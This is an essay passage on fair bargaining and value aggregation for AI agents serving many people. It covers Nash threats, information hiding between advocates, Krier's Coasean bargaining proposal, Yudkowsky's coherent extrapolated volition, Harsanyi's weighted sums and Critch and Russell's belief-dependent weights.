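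Gauthier's theory also bars people from improving their bargaining position by making others worse off. Without such a limit, a perfectly loyal advocate would look for threats to make. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended his own bargaining theory to cases where threats play a role. Suppose Karl can commit himself to blocking the shared drive with his van if talks over the $100 fail, which would cost him $10 and Rosa $40. His fallback is now −$10 and hers is −$40, so the Nash solution gives him $65 and her $35. Karl never has to block the drive, and the signed agreement would look voluntary on both sides.

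Gauthier's limit rules out the van, but it is harder to apply to the trumpet. Whether Matthew makes Luke worse off by playing, or is merely doing what he likes at home, depends on whether Luke has a right to quiet. Somebody has to settle that before the bargaining starts. *Justice as Optimific Bargaining* is more open about settling rights first, and answers Rawls by having the parties choose their fallbacks as rights, so that their bargaining power is equal. The fairness of the result then comes mostly from the choice of rights rather than from the bargain.

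A different defence is that fair division can emerge without anyone designing it. Brian Skyrms simulated populations whose members meet in pairs and each demand a third, half or two thirds of some good. If their demands add up to more than the whole, they get nothing. Successful strategies spread. In 62% of 10,000 trials with random starting populations, everyone ended up demanding half. This is encouraging for people in equal positions, but it doesn't help Luke, because everyone in Skyrms's game has the same fallback.

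### How loyalty can lose a good deal

Nash assumed that each side knows the other's preferences. A perfect advocate knows its own principal's wishes but not the other side's, and a loyal one has a reason to hide its principal's wishes. In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), a study of how AI agents could change markets, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect that consumers' agents may withhold information to get better prices.

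Suppose Karl wants to sell Rosa a bike that is worth $45 to him and $60 to her. Each knows only that the bike's value to the other is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Their advocates name prices at the same time, and if Rosa's is at least as high as Karl's, she buys the bike at the midpoint. If both advocates are honest, she pays $52.50. If only one is honest, Rosa's could save her $5 by saying $50, or Karl's could gain him $5 by saying $55, but if both do this, her price is below his and there is no sale.

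Each advocate weighs a better price against the risk of losing the deal. In one equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own strategy, the buyer's advocate offers $8.33 plus two thirds of what the bike is worth to the buyer, and the seller's advocate asks for $25 plus two thirds of what it is worth to the seller. Rosa's advocate offers $48.33 and Karl's asks for $55, so they miss a deal that would have gained Rosa and Karl $15 in total. Under these strategies, a sale happens only if the bike is worth at least $25 more to the buyer than to the seller. The advocates miss about 44% of worthwhile deals, but they lose only about 16% of the total possible gain because the missed deals are the least valuable ones.

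In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no change to the procedure can fully solve this problem. Their theorem covers a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for a good, act in their own interest and can refuse to trade. If the possible values overlap, so that neither can be sure a deal is worthwhile, no procedure can make every worthwhile trade happen without money from outside. They also showed that no procedure does better on average in the bike example than the one above.

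A subsidy would remove the advocates' reason to lie. Suppose Rosa pays whatever figure Karl's advocate gives, and Karl receives whatever figure Rosa's advocate gives. Neither advocate can then get a better price by lying, so both tell the truth. But Rosa pays $45 and Karl receives $60, so somebody else has to supply the other $15.

AI agents might offer another way out, because a person can't prove their own honesty but might be able to prove how their software works. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that both sides could commit their agents in advance to a protocol for sensitive questions, so that a job applicant's agent could ask about maternity leave without the question counting against her. If both advocates in the bike sale had to give a mediator the true figures, the sale would go through. But Rosa would do better with an advocate that said $50, so she has a reason to avoid an honest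 one unless Karl can insist on it.

The problem disappears when everyone knows that a trade is worthwhile, and it shrinks in markets with many buyers and sellers. It is harder to avoid between neighbours, who can't take their dispute to anyone else.

### Krier's proposal for bargaining at scale

Some writers want AI advocates to settle disputes between neighbours. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and a neighbour could reach a private deal without any regulation. Transaction costs usually stop them. Shahidi and colleagues describe these as the costs of learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that people keep to them. Agents could do much of this very cheaply. In a programme thesis for ARIA, a British research funding agency, Obadia (2026) looks forward to an era in which agents are "our faithful representatives"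 and do this work for us.

*Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, a 2025 essay by Seb Krier, gives the fullest version of the idea. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. In one example, a family has a child with asthma, so their agent sets a high price for diesel trucks to use their street. A delivery company's agent then decides whether to pay or take another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, everyone's agents drop the price at once.

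This has advantages over a ban, which treats a trivial journey and an urgent one alike. It would also make polluters pay for harm they now often cause for free. And people too scattered to organise could bargain together. Krier imagines the agents of 10,000 residents instantly forming a coalition against a factory.

Hidden limits are also a problem when many people have to agree. If a developer needs the consent of every homeowner on a street, each can hold out for an inflated price. Krier proposes a bargaining club in which each owner privately enters the lowest price they would accept, and software turns the figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. He says honesty is the best strategy because everyone receives the same price and exaggerating doesn't raise it.

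That is true only of owners whose figures don't set the price. Suppose three owners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $60,000. The lowest common price all three would accept is $60,000 each, or $180,000 in total. If the developer would pay up to $240,000, the third owner can claim to need $80,000 and get it. If the developer would pay only $150,000, the project fails, even though the owners' true minimums add up to $90,000. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that as more people can block a project, the chance of agreement can fall towards zero, even when the project is clearly worthwhile.

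Krier would also tax people who name very high prices, charging them each year a percentage of the price they claim. A 2% tax on a claim of $200,000 would cost $4,000 a year, which would deter most bluffers. But a retired couple who honestly feel that strongly about losing their view would owe the same amount, and they might have to understate their claim because they can't afford the tax.

Bargaining can also create problems when it takes very little effort. Shahidi and colleagues point out that when AI makes it almost effortless to apply for jobs, employers receive too many applications to read. Agents that can make a claim about every passing truck might likewise make far too many claims. Shahidi and colleagues also stress that a more efficient market doesn't determine who benefits.

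### Why willingness to pay favours the rich

Suppose two families live on parallel streets, and each has a child with equally bad asthma. One family earns $20,000 a year and the other earns $200,000. Each would pay 1% of its income to keep a truck off its street, which is $200 for the poorer family and $2,000 for the richer one. The trucking company saves $500 if the truck takes either street instead of the ring road.

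If the company has a right to drive where it likes, the richer family can outbid the poorer one, and the truck takes the poorer family's street. If the families have a right to clean air, the company has to pay. The richer family wants more than the company would save, so the company pays the poorer one between $200 and $500, or $350 under the Nash solution. The truck drives past the poorer family's child in both cases, but her family gets money for it only if it has a right to clean air.

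A coalition doesn't fix this, because it adds up offers that already reflect income. Ten families like the poorer one would together offer only as much as a single family like the richer one, even though each advocate has reported its principal's wishes with perfect accuracy.

For more serious harms, the starting rights can also decide what happens. Suppose each doubling of a family's income does it the same amount of good, and living beside a new chemical plant would be as bad for the poorer family as losing half its $20,000 income. The family would pay at most $10,000 a year to stop the plant but would want $20,000 a year to accept it, because only doubling its income would make up for the harm. If the plant would earn $15,000 a year, it opens if its owner has the right to build and doesn't open if the family has the right to refuse. In both cases no further deal could make both sides better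 off, so even perfect bargaining can't determine which outcome is right.

Krier accepts this. He gives the example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply because he needs the money now, and calls the initial allocation of rights a constitutional choice. He defends his proposal by arguing that rich people already get their way in many disputes without paying anyone. Under the proposal, a billionaire who wanted to close a public beach for a party would have to make a public offer to everybody who would lose access, which is an improvement on having a private word with an official.

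### Equal budgets, protected rights and limits on trade

One of Krier's remedies is to give people vouchers for advocates, just as governments pay for public defenders. Like universal basic agency, this would guarantee everyone an agent, but it wouldn't help the poorer family above because their advocate is already perfect.

He also suggests an equal allocation of credits that people could spend as they liked. If every household had 100 credits a year for local disputes, the families' bids would show how much the truck mattered compared with their other complaints, whatever their incomes. This is a much better answer, but households couldn't be allowed to sell their credits. Otherwise the poorer family might sell its credits to pay the rent, and the richer one would outbid it again.

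Equal budgets also favour people with few problems. A night-shift worker with asthma might have to spread her 100 credits over trucks, noise, dust and street lighting, while a neighbour with one complaint could spend all 100 on it. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin met a similar difficulty in 1981, when he proposed that a division is fair if people could reach it in an auction with equal budgets. He added compensation for disabilities, based on the insurance people would have bought if they had all faced the same risk. A local credit scheme would need something similar, and somebody would have to decide what counts as a disadvantage.

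Equal votes are another option. Krier wants agents to switch between bargaining, where the outcome depends on willingness to pay, and democratic negotiation, where everyone has the same weight. He lists the character of a neighbourhood as a matter for equal votes, but in his example of an ugly building, the developer and homeowners settle it with money. If Krier himself treats the same issue both ways, residents will probably disagree about how to treat it too. And as with Habermolt's rankings, votes don't reflect how strongly people feel, so sixty households that slightly prefer a shorter drive could outvote forty whose children have trouble breathing.

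Protected rights would do more for the people with most to lose, because a right changes what happens if no deal is reached. A right to refuse the chemical plant stops it from opening, and a rule of silence gives Luke four times as many evenings. Krier would start from the rights the law already recognises and leave any changes to democratic politics. This is practical because markets need stable rules. But existing rights partly reflect who had power when courts and parliaments made them, and Rawls later held that such historical advantages should not affect an agreement on society's basic principles.

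The law can also forbid some trades. Krier would ban buying permission to create catastrophic risks such as man-made pandemics. The law could arguably go further and protect basic safety, so that a company couldn't pay a poor family to live with dangerous air. But the family may want the money, and a ban on the truck in the earlier example would cost it $350. Whether a ban helps depends on how the other side responds. If the law forbids letting unheated flats, a landlord might put in a heater, which would leave the tenant better off than any bargain her advocate could have struck. But he might instead leave the flat empty, and she would lose a home she was willing to take.

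## One AI for everyone and the proposal of coherent extrapolated volition

When advocates bargain, the person who loses least by walking away does well. A single AI that made the decision itself could ignore that advantage, but its designers would have to decide whose values it serves and how much each person counts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI safety, addressed the most extreme version of this problem in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He asked what goal people should give a superintelligence, an AI so much more capable than humans that its goal would shape humanity's whole future.

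### How the proposal works

"Volition" is Yudkowsky's word for what a person would want with better information and judgement. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is box A and his volition is box B. The AI would start with a model of each living person's mind and predict what that person would want after four changes:

- They know more. Fred would ask for box B.
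- They think faster. Someone planning an elaborate way to reach a banana would find the simple way.
- They are more like the people they wish they were. Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own. The AI would leave the killing out.
- They have grown up further together. The AI would predict how people would influence each other, since nobody forms their values alone.

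The AI would then look for coherence, meaning strong agreement among many people that no strong disagreement cancels out. It would weigh how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a weak and confused preference held by 60% of people could lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%.

Finally, the AI would act only where people's idealised values agree. Yudkowsky's later Arbital article, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives two examples. Nearly everyone would object to a machine that turned them into paperclips, so the AI would prevent that. It would let people choose their own pizza toppings, because they would still disagree about those. If it found no agreement anywhere, it would shut down safely rather than guess.

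Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose it predicts, with 80% confidence, that our distant future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. That is a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but a fairly good one to stop anyone from destroying all of it.

The AI would first use people's idealised values to determine what should replace it, which could be a constitution, a different AI or no AI at all. Within days of writing his rules about agreement, Yudkowsky decided they might belong in a later system, because requiring broad agreement at the start could make the programmers' first design too hard to replace.

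Nobody knows how to build an AI that carries out coherent extrapolated volition, and Yudkowsky's Arbital article recommends against trying it with the first very capable AI, which should be given a limited task instead. The proposal is still useful for thinking about a single AI for everyone because it removes the practical difficulties. The AI it describes doesn't have to please its makers and understands people better than they understand themselves, so any remaining unfairness comes from the design.

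### Why include every living person

Yudkowsky argues that the programmers have no better claim to decide the future than anybody else. Suppose Dennis thinks he should own the world. Yudkowsky would ask other people what policy the programmers should follow, but delete each adviser's own name from their advice. The advisers couldn't recommend themselves and would have little reason to recommend Dennis.

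Yudkowsky then imagines that terrorists are building the AI and are careful enough to worry about their own mistakes. The rest of us would advise them not to rely on their present beliefs and to include everyone, not only people who share their religion. The terrorists would want an atheist programmer to follow the same advice. Yudkowsky concludes that he should follow it too, since he can't assume that he is the one who happens to be right.

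Including everyone could also reduce conflict. If the AI will serve whoever builds it, every group has a reason to build it first. The Arbital article compares the proposal to a scientific method. Two physicists who disagree about the mass of an electron can still agree on how to measure it. Similarly, people who want different futures might agree on a procedure before they know its result.

Giving an AI a fixed list of today's values would also stop moral progress. The ancient Greeks might have told a superintelligence to give people glorious deaths in battle, and our descendants may find some of our values just as odd.

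The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought these arguments to a wider audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). He also considered telling the AI to do whatever is morally right, so that nobody would have to choose whose wishes count. But doing what is morally right might require sacrifices that almost nobody would want to make. He discusses a compromise in which the AI rules out morally impermissible actions and chooses among the rest according to humanity's idealised wishes. The AI would then need a correct account of what is permissible, which is much of what Yudkowsky hoped to avoid writing down.

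The fairest design isn't always the one that best avoids conflict. A reader commenting on the Arbital article points out that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators. A president with an army would count for one part in eight billion, the same as a shepherd. That may well be fair, but it gives the president a reason to stop the project. A design meant only to keep the peace would give the most weight to whoever could do the most damage.

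Yudkowsky might reply that a far richer world could give everyone a good life, so people would have less to fight over. The same reader accepts this for people who just want to live happily. But many people also care about how everyone else lives, and a bigger economy can't satisfy both someone who wants a world without meat and someone who wants cattle ranching to continue.

### Who belongs in the extrapolation base

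Yudkowsky proposes that the AI extrapolate the values of everyone alive when it starts running. If leaving others out is a mistake, he expects the AI to correct it by following the idealised values of the living. Bostrom considered a similar proposal, which starts with living adults and uses their extrapolated values to determine whether to add anyone else.

This is a reasonable safeguard against errors that those inside the base would want to fix, but it is much less reassuring to those outside. Suppose the programmers included only men, on the grounds that men with idealised values would surely add women if that were right. Even if the men did add them, women's inclusion would depend on men's generosity. Anyone who uses this reasoning to leave out another group needs to explain why that case is different.

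Infants are alive, so Yudkowsky includes them, but it isn't clear what the AI would extrapolate. Yudkowsky notes that a six-month-old's mind contains no plan to become an adult. The expectation that the baby will become one comes from genes and parents. To give the baby adult values, the AI would have to imagine an upbringing, and the same baby might become a monk in one and a banker in another. Whoever chose the upbringing would therefore largely determine the baby's vote. Still, there are reasons to include infants. They will live with the results for longer than anyone else, and the Arbital article says that ignoring powerless people who are alive seems worse than ignoring the dead.

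One option is for the AI to count a baby's interests, such as food, safety and affection, without guessing what values the baby would grow up to have. But then somebody has to decide how much those interests weigh against adults' wishes, and whoever does so acts as a trustee the baby didn't choose.

Future people have an even bigger stake, because there may be far more of them. If a trillion people will live after us and everyone counts equally, the eight billion alive today would have less than 1% of the total weight. But who will exist depends partly on what the AI does, and it could make almost any plan popular by creating only people who would like it. Leaving future people out avoids this problem, but then nothing protects them if the living turn out not to care much about them.

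The dead raise no such puzzle about who exists, and some of them had firm views about the future. The Arbital article leaves them out partly because they can't complain, which explains why excluding them is safe but not why it is fair.

Yudkowsky gives three reasons for leaving animals out of coherent extrapolated volition. First, if animals matter, people's idealised values will protect them anyway, whereas including them from the start could lock in a mistake. Second, animals might want terrible things once their wishes were extrapolated. Third, people who care about animals can use their own influence to protect them, which he thinks is fairer than giving their cause an advantage from the outset.

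He admits that the first two reasons would also justify including only the people who build the AI, since they could care about everyone else's welfare without giving them a vote, and other people might want terrible things too. He answers that animals don't sponsor the project and can't withdraw support from it, so their exclusion again comes down to power. The best argument for including animals is that a pig's suffering matters whether or not any human objects to it, and the best argument against is that "what a pig would want if it knew more" may not mean anything. Counting animals' interests fits both points better than extrapolating their values, and their protection would no longer depend entirely on human kindness.

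People with cruel values are harder to deal with, because including them could hurt everyone else. Yudkowsky considered a world in which 80% of people remain selfish after idealisation. They might vote to let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them, since the rule would not harm the voters themselves. He still refused to build in a list of rights, because he expected to get some of them wrong. He suggested appointing a "Last Judge", one person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or stop it.

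The Arbital article describes a more elaborate check. The AI would separately extrapolate the idealised values of the project's contributors, weighted by their contribution, and use them to approve or reject the result for humanity as a whole. If the result was rejected, the AI would try again, leaving out the parts of people's values that would lead them to ignore everyone else's welfare if they had the power. If the second result was rejected too, the AI would shut down. This would protect the victims of a cruel majority, but it would give the contributors a veto that nobody else has, despite the argument that they deserve no special say.

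Even a small cruel minority could do a lot of damage under some rules. In a 2023 note there, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting a problem in a design where the idealised values negotiate and, if talks fail, one person chosen at random decides everything. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If talks fail, the expected value for everyone else is

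$$0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 100 = -0.01$$

They would do better to give the cruel 1% everything in return for a promise not to hurt anyone.

Designers could instead keep cruel people in the base and leave out their cruel wishes. A sadist's wish to be warm and fed would count, but his wish to hurt somebody wouldn't. The economist John Harsanyi favoured excluding malicious preferences. This approach treats the sadist much better than excluding him altogether, but somebody has to define malice. Most people would agree that a wish to torture is malicious, but they would agree less about a wish to see criminals suffer.

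AI systems might one day have interests too. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that acceptable AI development must neither create AI systems that threaten humanity nor mistreat any that deserve moral consideration. If some do deserve it, leaving them out would repeat the old mistake of excluding those whose interests should count. But developers choose much of what an AI wants and can copy it easily. If each copy counted as much as a person, a company that ran ten billion copies would outvote humanity. Protecting an AI's interests, for instance by banning experiments that make it suffer, carries less of this risk, though a company could still multiply the copies that need protection.

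### When people would reject their own idealised values

A person in the base may not recognise the values that the AI attributes to them. Yudkowsky calls this gap "distance". At a short distance, the person would readily agree once they heard the explanation. At a medium distance, they would need a long education first. At a long distance, the result would baffle them.

The tenant's two-year lease is a short-distance case, because a minute's arithmetic about moving costs would probably persuade her. But suppose a devout farmer wants his village to keep its church, and the AI predicts that he would lose his faith after thirty years of study. If it counts him among those who don't care about the church, it isn't representing the farmer as he is now, a man who has heard arguments against his religion and rejected them.

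Yudkowsky accepts this point when one human acts for another. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend who acts against his wishes can't claim to be following his volition. Yudkowsky sets this limit because humans predict each other too unreliably and are too inclined to meddle in other people's lives "for their own good". He thinks a superintelligence calls for different precautions, and he would let it go further than a friend could.

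The best argument for going further is that people's present objections may be bad ones. Yudkowsky imagines Americans from 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Many would be horrified by interracial marriage, and if they had held a veto, they would have blocked changes we are right to value. Any good future would probably include something that would horrify us too.

That argument supports giving idealised values some authority, but not treating them as the person's own voice. Pitkin holds that a representative who goes against someone's wishes owes them an explanation. Yudkowsky thought the AI would harm people by arguing with them or even showing its reasoning, because they might stop working out their own philosophies. He also says nobody has a duty to change their mind to match the result. So the farmer would be free to disagree, but he might never learn why the AI counted him as it did.

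An idealised self may also give bad advice to the person it is based on. The philosopher David Sobel objected that someone with perfect knowledge and abilities might see their ordinary life as we would see life after severe brain damage, and decide that it wasn't worth living. A reader of the Arbital article suggests giving the idealised self only the knowledge and skills that the actual person could gain with enough time. The idealised self would then be less likely to despair, because it could see a way to improve the person's life.

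Acting on a person's idealised values is easiest to accept when it protects them from a danger they don't know about. If someone asks for orange juice without knowing it is poisoned, almost anyone would want the AI to refuse. Removing the farmer's church is different because he knows exactly what he would lose. Yudkowsky's preference for preventing things over imposing them helps here, but it wouldn't settle every case, because closing the church and keeping it open against the wishes of other villagers could both count as imposing something.

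### Adding up everyone's gains

When people's idealised values conflict, the AI may still have to choose. The usual formula adds up everyone's gains, with a weight for each person. Harsanyi gave the main argument for this in 1955. He assumed that each person has consistent preferences over risky prospects, so that expected utility describes them, and that whoever decides for the group does too. He also assumed that the group's ranking respects unanimity. In a common version, two prospects rank equally if everyone finds them equally good, and one ranks higher if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other. Given shared beliefs about how likely each outcome is, the group must then rank prospects by

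$$W = w_1U_1 + w_2U_2 + \dots + w_nU_n$$

Here $U_i$ is person $i$'s utility and $w_i$ is a positive weight. The theorem doesn't say what the weights should be.

The example of Luke the pianist and Matthew the trumpeter shows how much that leaves open. On the earlier scale from 0 to 1, Luke playing alone is worth 1 to him and about 0.22 to Matthew, or about 1.22 in total. Matthew playing alone is worth 0.5 to Luke and 1 to himself, or 1.5 in total. With equal weights, the AI would have Matthew play every evening. Matthew's threat to play over Luke no longer helps him, because the sum doesn't include what happens if talks fail. But Luke ends up with even less than he got from bargaining.

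Now suppose that music matters twice as much to Luke, so his scale should run from 0 to 2. Luke playing alone is then worth 2.22 in total and Matthew playing alone is worth 2, so Luke plays every evening. Doubling Luke's utility scale has the same effect as doubling his weight. Each man would still make the same choices between evenings and between lotteries over evenings, so we can't tell from their choices which scale is right.

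The AI therefore needs some way to compare one person's gains with another's. It could set each person's best and worst outcomes at 1 and 0, as in the example. But if a decision could cost one person a parking space and another her sight, this rule would count both losses as equal. Harsanyi thought we could compare by imagining ourselves in each person's position with that person's tastes. Most of us would then judge losing one's sight to be worse than losing a parking space, but two honest people might still disagree about the piano.

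A superintelligence could imagine other people's lives much more accurately than we can, and perhaps measure how strongly they feel. Its designers would still have to decide whether strength of feeling is what counts. Suppose Matthew feels every small disappointment intensely, while Luke has trained himself to accept bad luck. Adding up their feelings would favor Matthew because of his temperament.

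A designer who wants to show special concern for people who are badly off also has to do it through the weights. The designer could give poor people higher weights at the start, but Harsanyi's formula doesn't allow those weights to rise later for whoever turns out to be unlucky. The formula already gives more value to a poor person's extra dollar if that dollar does more good. Some philosophers think fairness requires more than this, and they reject at least one of his assumptions.

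### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's result assumes that everyone agrees about how likely things are. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) considered people with different beliefs who jointly build an AI and want it to follow a Pareto-optimal policy, judging each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs. They proved that such a policy usually has to shift each person's weight according to how well their beliefs predicted what the AI observed.

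Suppose two towns, North and South, share an AI that manages their river. North thinks there is an 80% chance of a flood this year, and South thinks there is a 20% chance. If there is a flood, North's new weight is

$$w'_N = \frac{w_N\,p_N}{w_N\,p_N + w_S\,p_S} = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

Here $w_N$ and $w_S$ are the starting weights, and $p_N$ and $p_S$ are the probabilities each town gave to a flood. South's weight falls to 0.2. From then on, the AI would accept South losing almost four units if North gained one. If the same thing happened again the next year, the weights would become about 0.94 and 0.06. If the first year had been dry, South's weight would have been 0.8.

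The policy works like a bet. In Critch and Russell's example, Alice is 90% sure that a cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Half the cake is worth 20 to each of them, and the whole cake is worth 30. If they split it, each gets 20. If Alice gets the whole cake when it is red and Bob gets it when it is green, each expects $0.9 \times 30 = 27$. Both prefer the bet, although neither cares about the colour. An AI could not give both of them an expected value of 27 if it kept the weights on their preferences fixed after seeing the cake.

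People who agree to this in advance aren't being tricked, because Critch and Russell assume in their mathematics that these people know each other's beliefs, have had the chance to change their minds, and still disagree. Refusing to let them bet would leave both worse off by their own estimates. Critch and Russell also had a larger reason to want attractive terms. If two countries can't agree on how a shared AI should behave, they may race to build separate ones and neglect safety.

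But Alice and Bob can't both be right about their prospects. Each expects 27, or 54 in total, yet the bet gives them 30 between them whatever the colour. Splitting the cake would give them 40. The economist Philippe Mongin used the term "spurious unanimity" for this kind of agreement, in which people agree on the choice only because they disagree about the facts. That makes their consent weaker evidence that the deal is good for them.

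Agreement in advance also does little to justify the result to people who took no part in it. South's children would inherit a weight of 0.2 because their parents misjudged a river, and the AI would apply it to schools and hospitals as well as flood defences. If North predicted better because it could afford river gauges and South couldn't, the weights would turn a difference in wealth into a lasting difference in power. Consent is a much more convincing justification for a small bet between informed adults, such as one over a cake. For a shared AI that runs two towns, a minimum weight would protect the loser, though at least one town would then expect to gain less from the deal.

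Yudkowsky's proposal would mostly avoid these bets, because people who knew everything the AI knew would agree about the river. Their weights could then stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem. But the AI would ignore the towns' current beliefs, even though the towns would be willing to bet on them.

### Treating people's claims fairly

Another approach starts from what people could justify to each other. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel argues that the main task is to find fair principles for AI that people could endorse despite their different moral beliefs, not to discover the true morality. Gabriel and Keeling develop this view in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025). They criticise two common goals for AI, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", because neither gives enough guidance when an AI affects several parties, or provides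 a justification to those parties for how it treats them. They would align AI with principles produced by a fair process. These could vary by setting, so a letting agent and a hospital system might follow different ones.

A delivery route shows how this could differ from adding up gains. Suppose that sending trucks down a street gets 10,000 people their parcels an hour earlier, a gain of one unit each, but gives one child an asthma attack that harms her by 5,000 units. If the AI weighs everyone's gains and losses equally, it sends the trucks. But it would be hard to justify that rule to the child, because nobody else would lose anything comparable if the parcels came later. The philosopher Thomas Scanlon's test is whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle, and she could. Her family's income doesn't affect the answer, whereas it did when the families had to bid against each other.

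Comparing people one at a time can also go wrong. If an AI can prevent either one person's broken leg or 10,000 people's broken arms, the person facing the broken leg has the strongest individual complaint, but hardly anyone would want the AI to choose that person. Supporters of Scanlon's test can let numbers count in such cases, but they then need to say when numbers count, and they are partly adding up gains again.

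Fairness may also require chance. Suppose two patients have an equal need for the same kidney. Tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to the first patient, but a weighted sum ranks the coin toss no higher. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk on randomness in algorithmic decisions, draws on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. This could mean giving a patient whose claim is twice as strong a two-in-three chance of getting the kidney. Many people would rather give it to her outright, especially if the other patient could manage without it.

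A more basic objection is that people may never agree on principles. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also favour aligning AI with standards that people agree on. They reply that politics can change which agreements are possible and that everyone has a reason to avoid the worst outcomes. Their reply is plausible for catastrophes, which Yudkowsky's AI would also prevent, but it is less helpful for the church or the trucks, where each side could manage without an agreement.

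In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) examine three current alignment methods: collecting the public's views, training on people's ratings of a model's answers, and training a model to follow a written constitution. They argue that where people reasonably disagree about morals, none of these gives enough reason to believe the AI's answer or enough political legitimacy to act on it. A fair process of the kind Gabriel and Keeling want might be more legitimate, because people can accept a decision they think is wrong if they had a proper say in it.

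It also matters whether people must actually accept the principles or only be able to accept them. If they must actually accept them, one stubborn or cruel person can block everything. If it is enough that a reasonable person would accept them, somebody has to decide who is reasonable, and the sadist's objection disappears much as it would under Yudkowsky's third change. But Gabriel and Keeling's approach calls for a justification that the people concerned can examine and dispute, which the farmer would never get from Yudkowsky's silent AI.

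The process would still have to settle who takes part. Babies and pigs can't accept or reject a principle, so somebody would have to speak for them, and the people already taking part would choose who.
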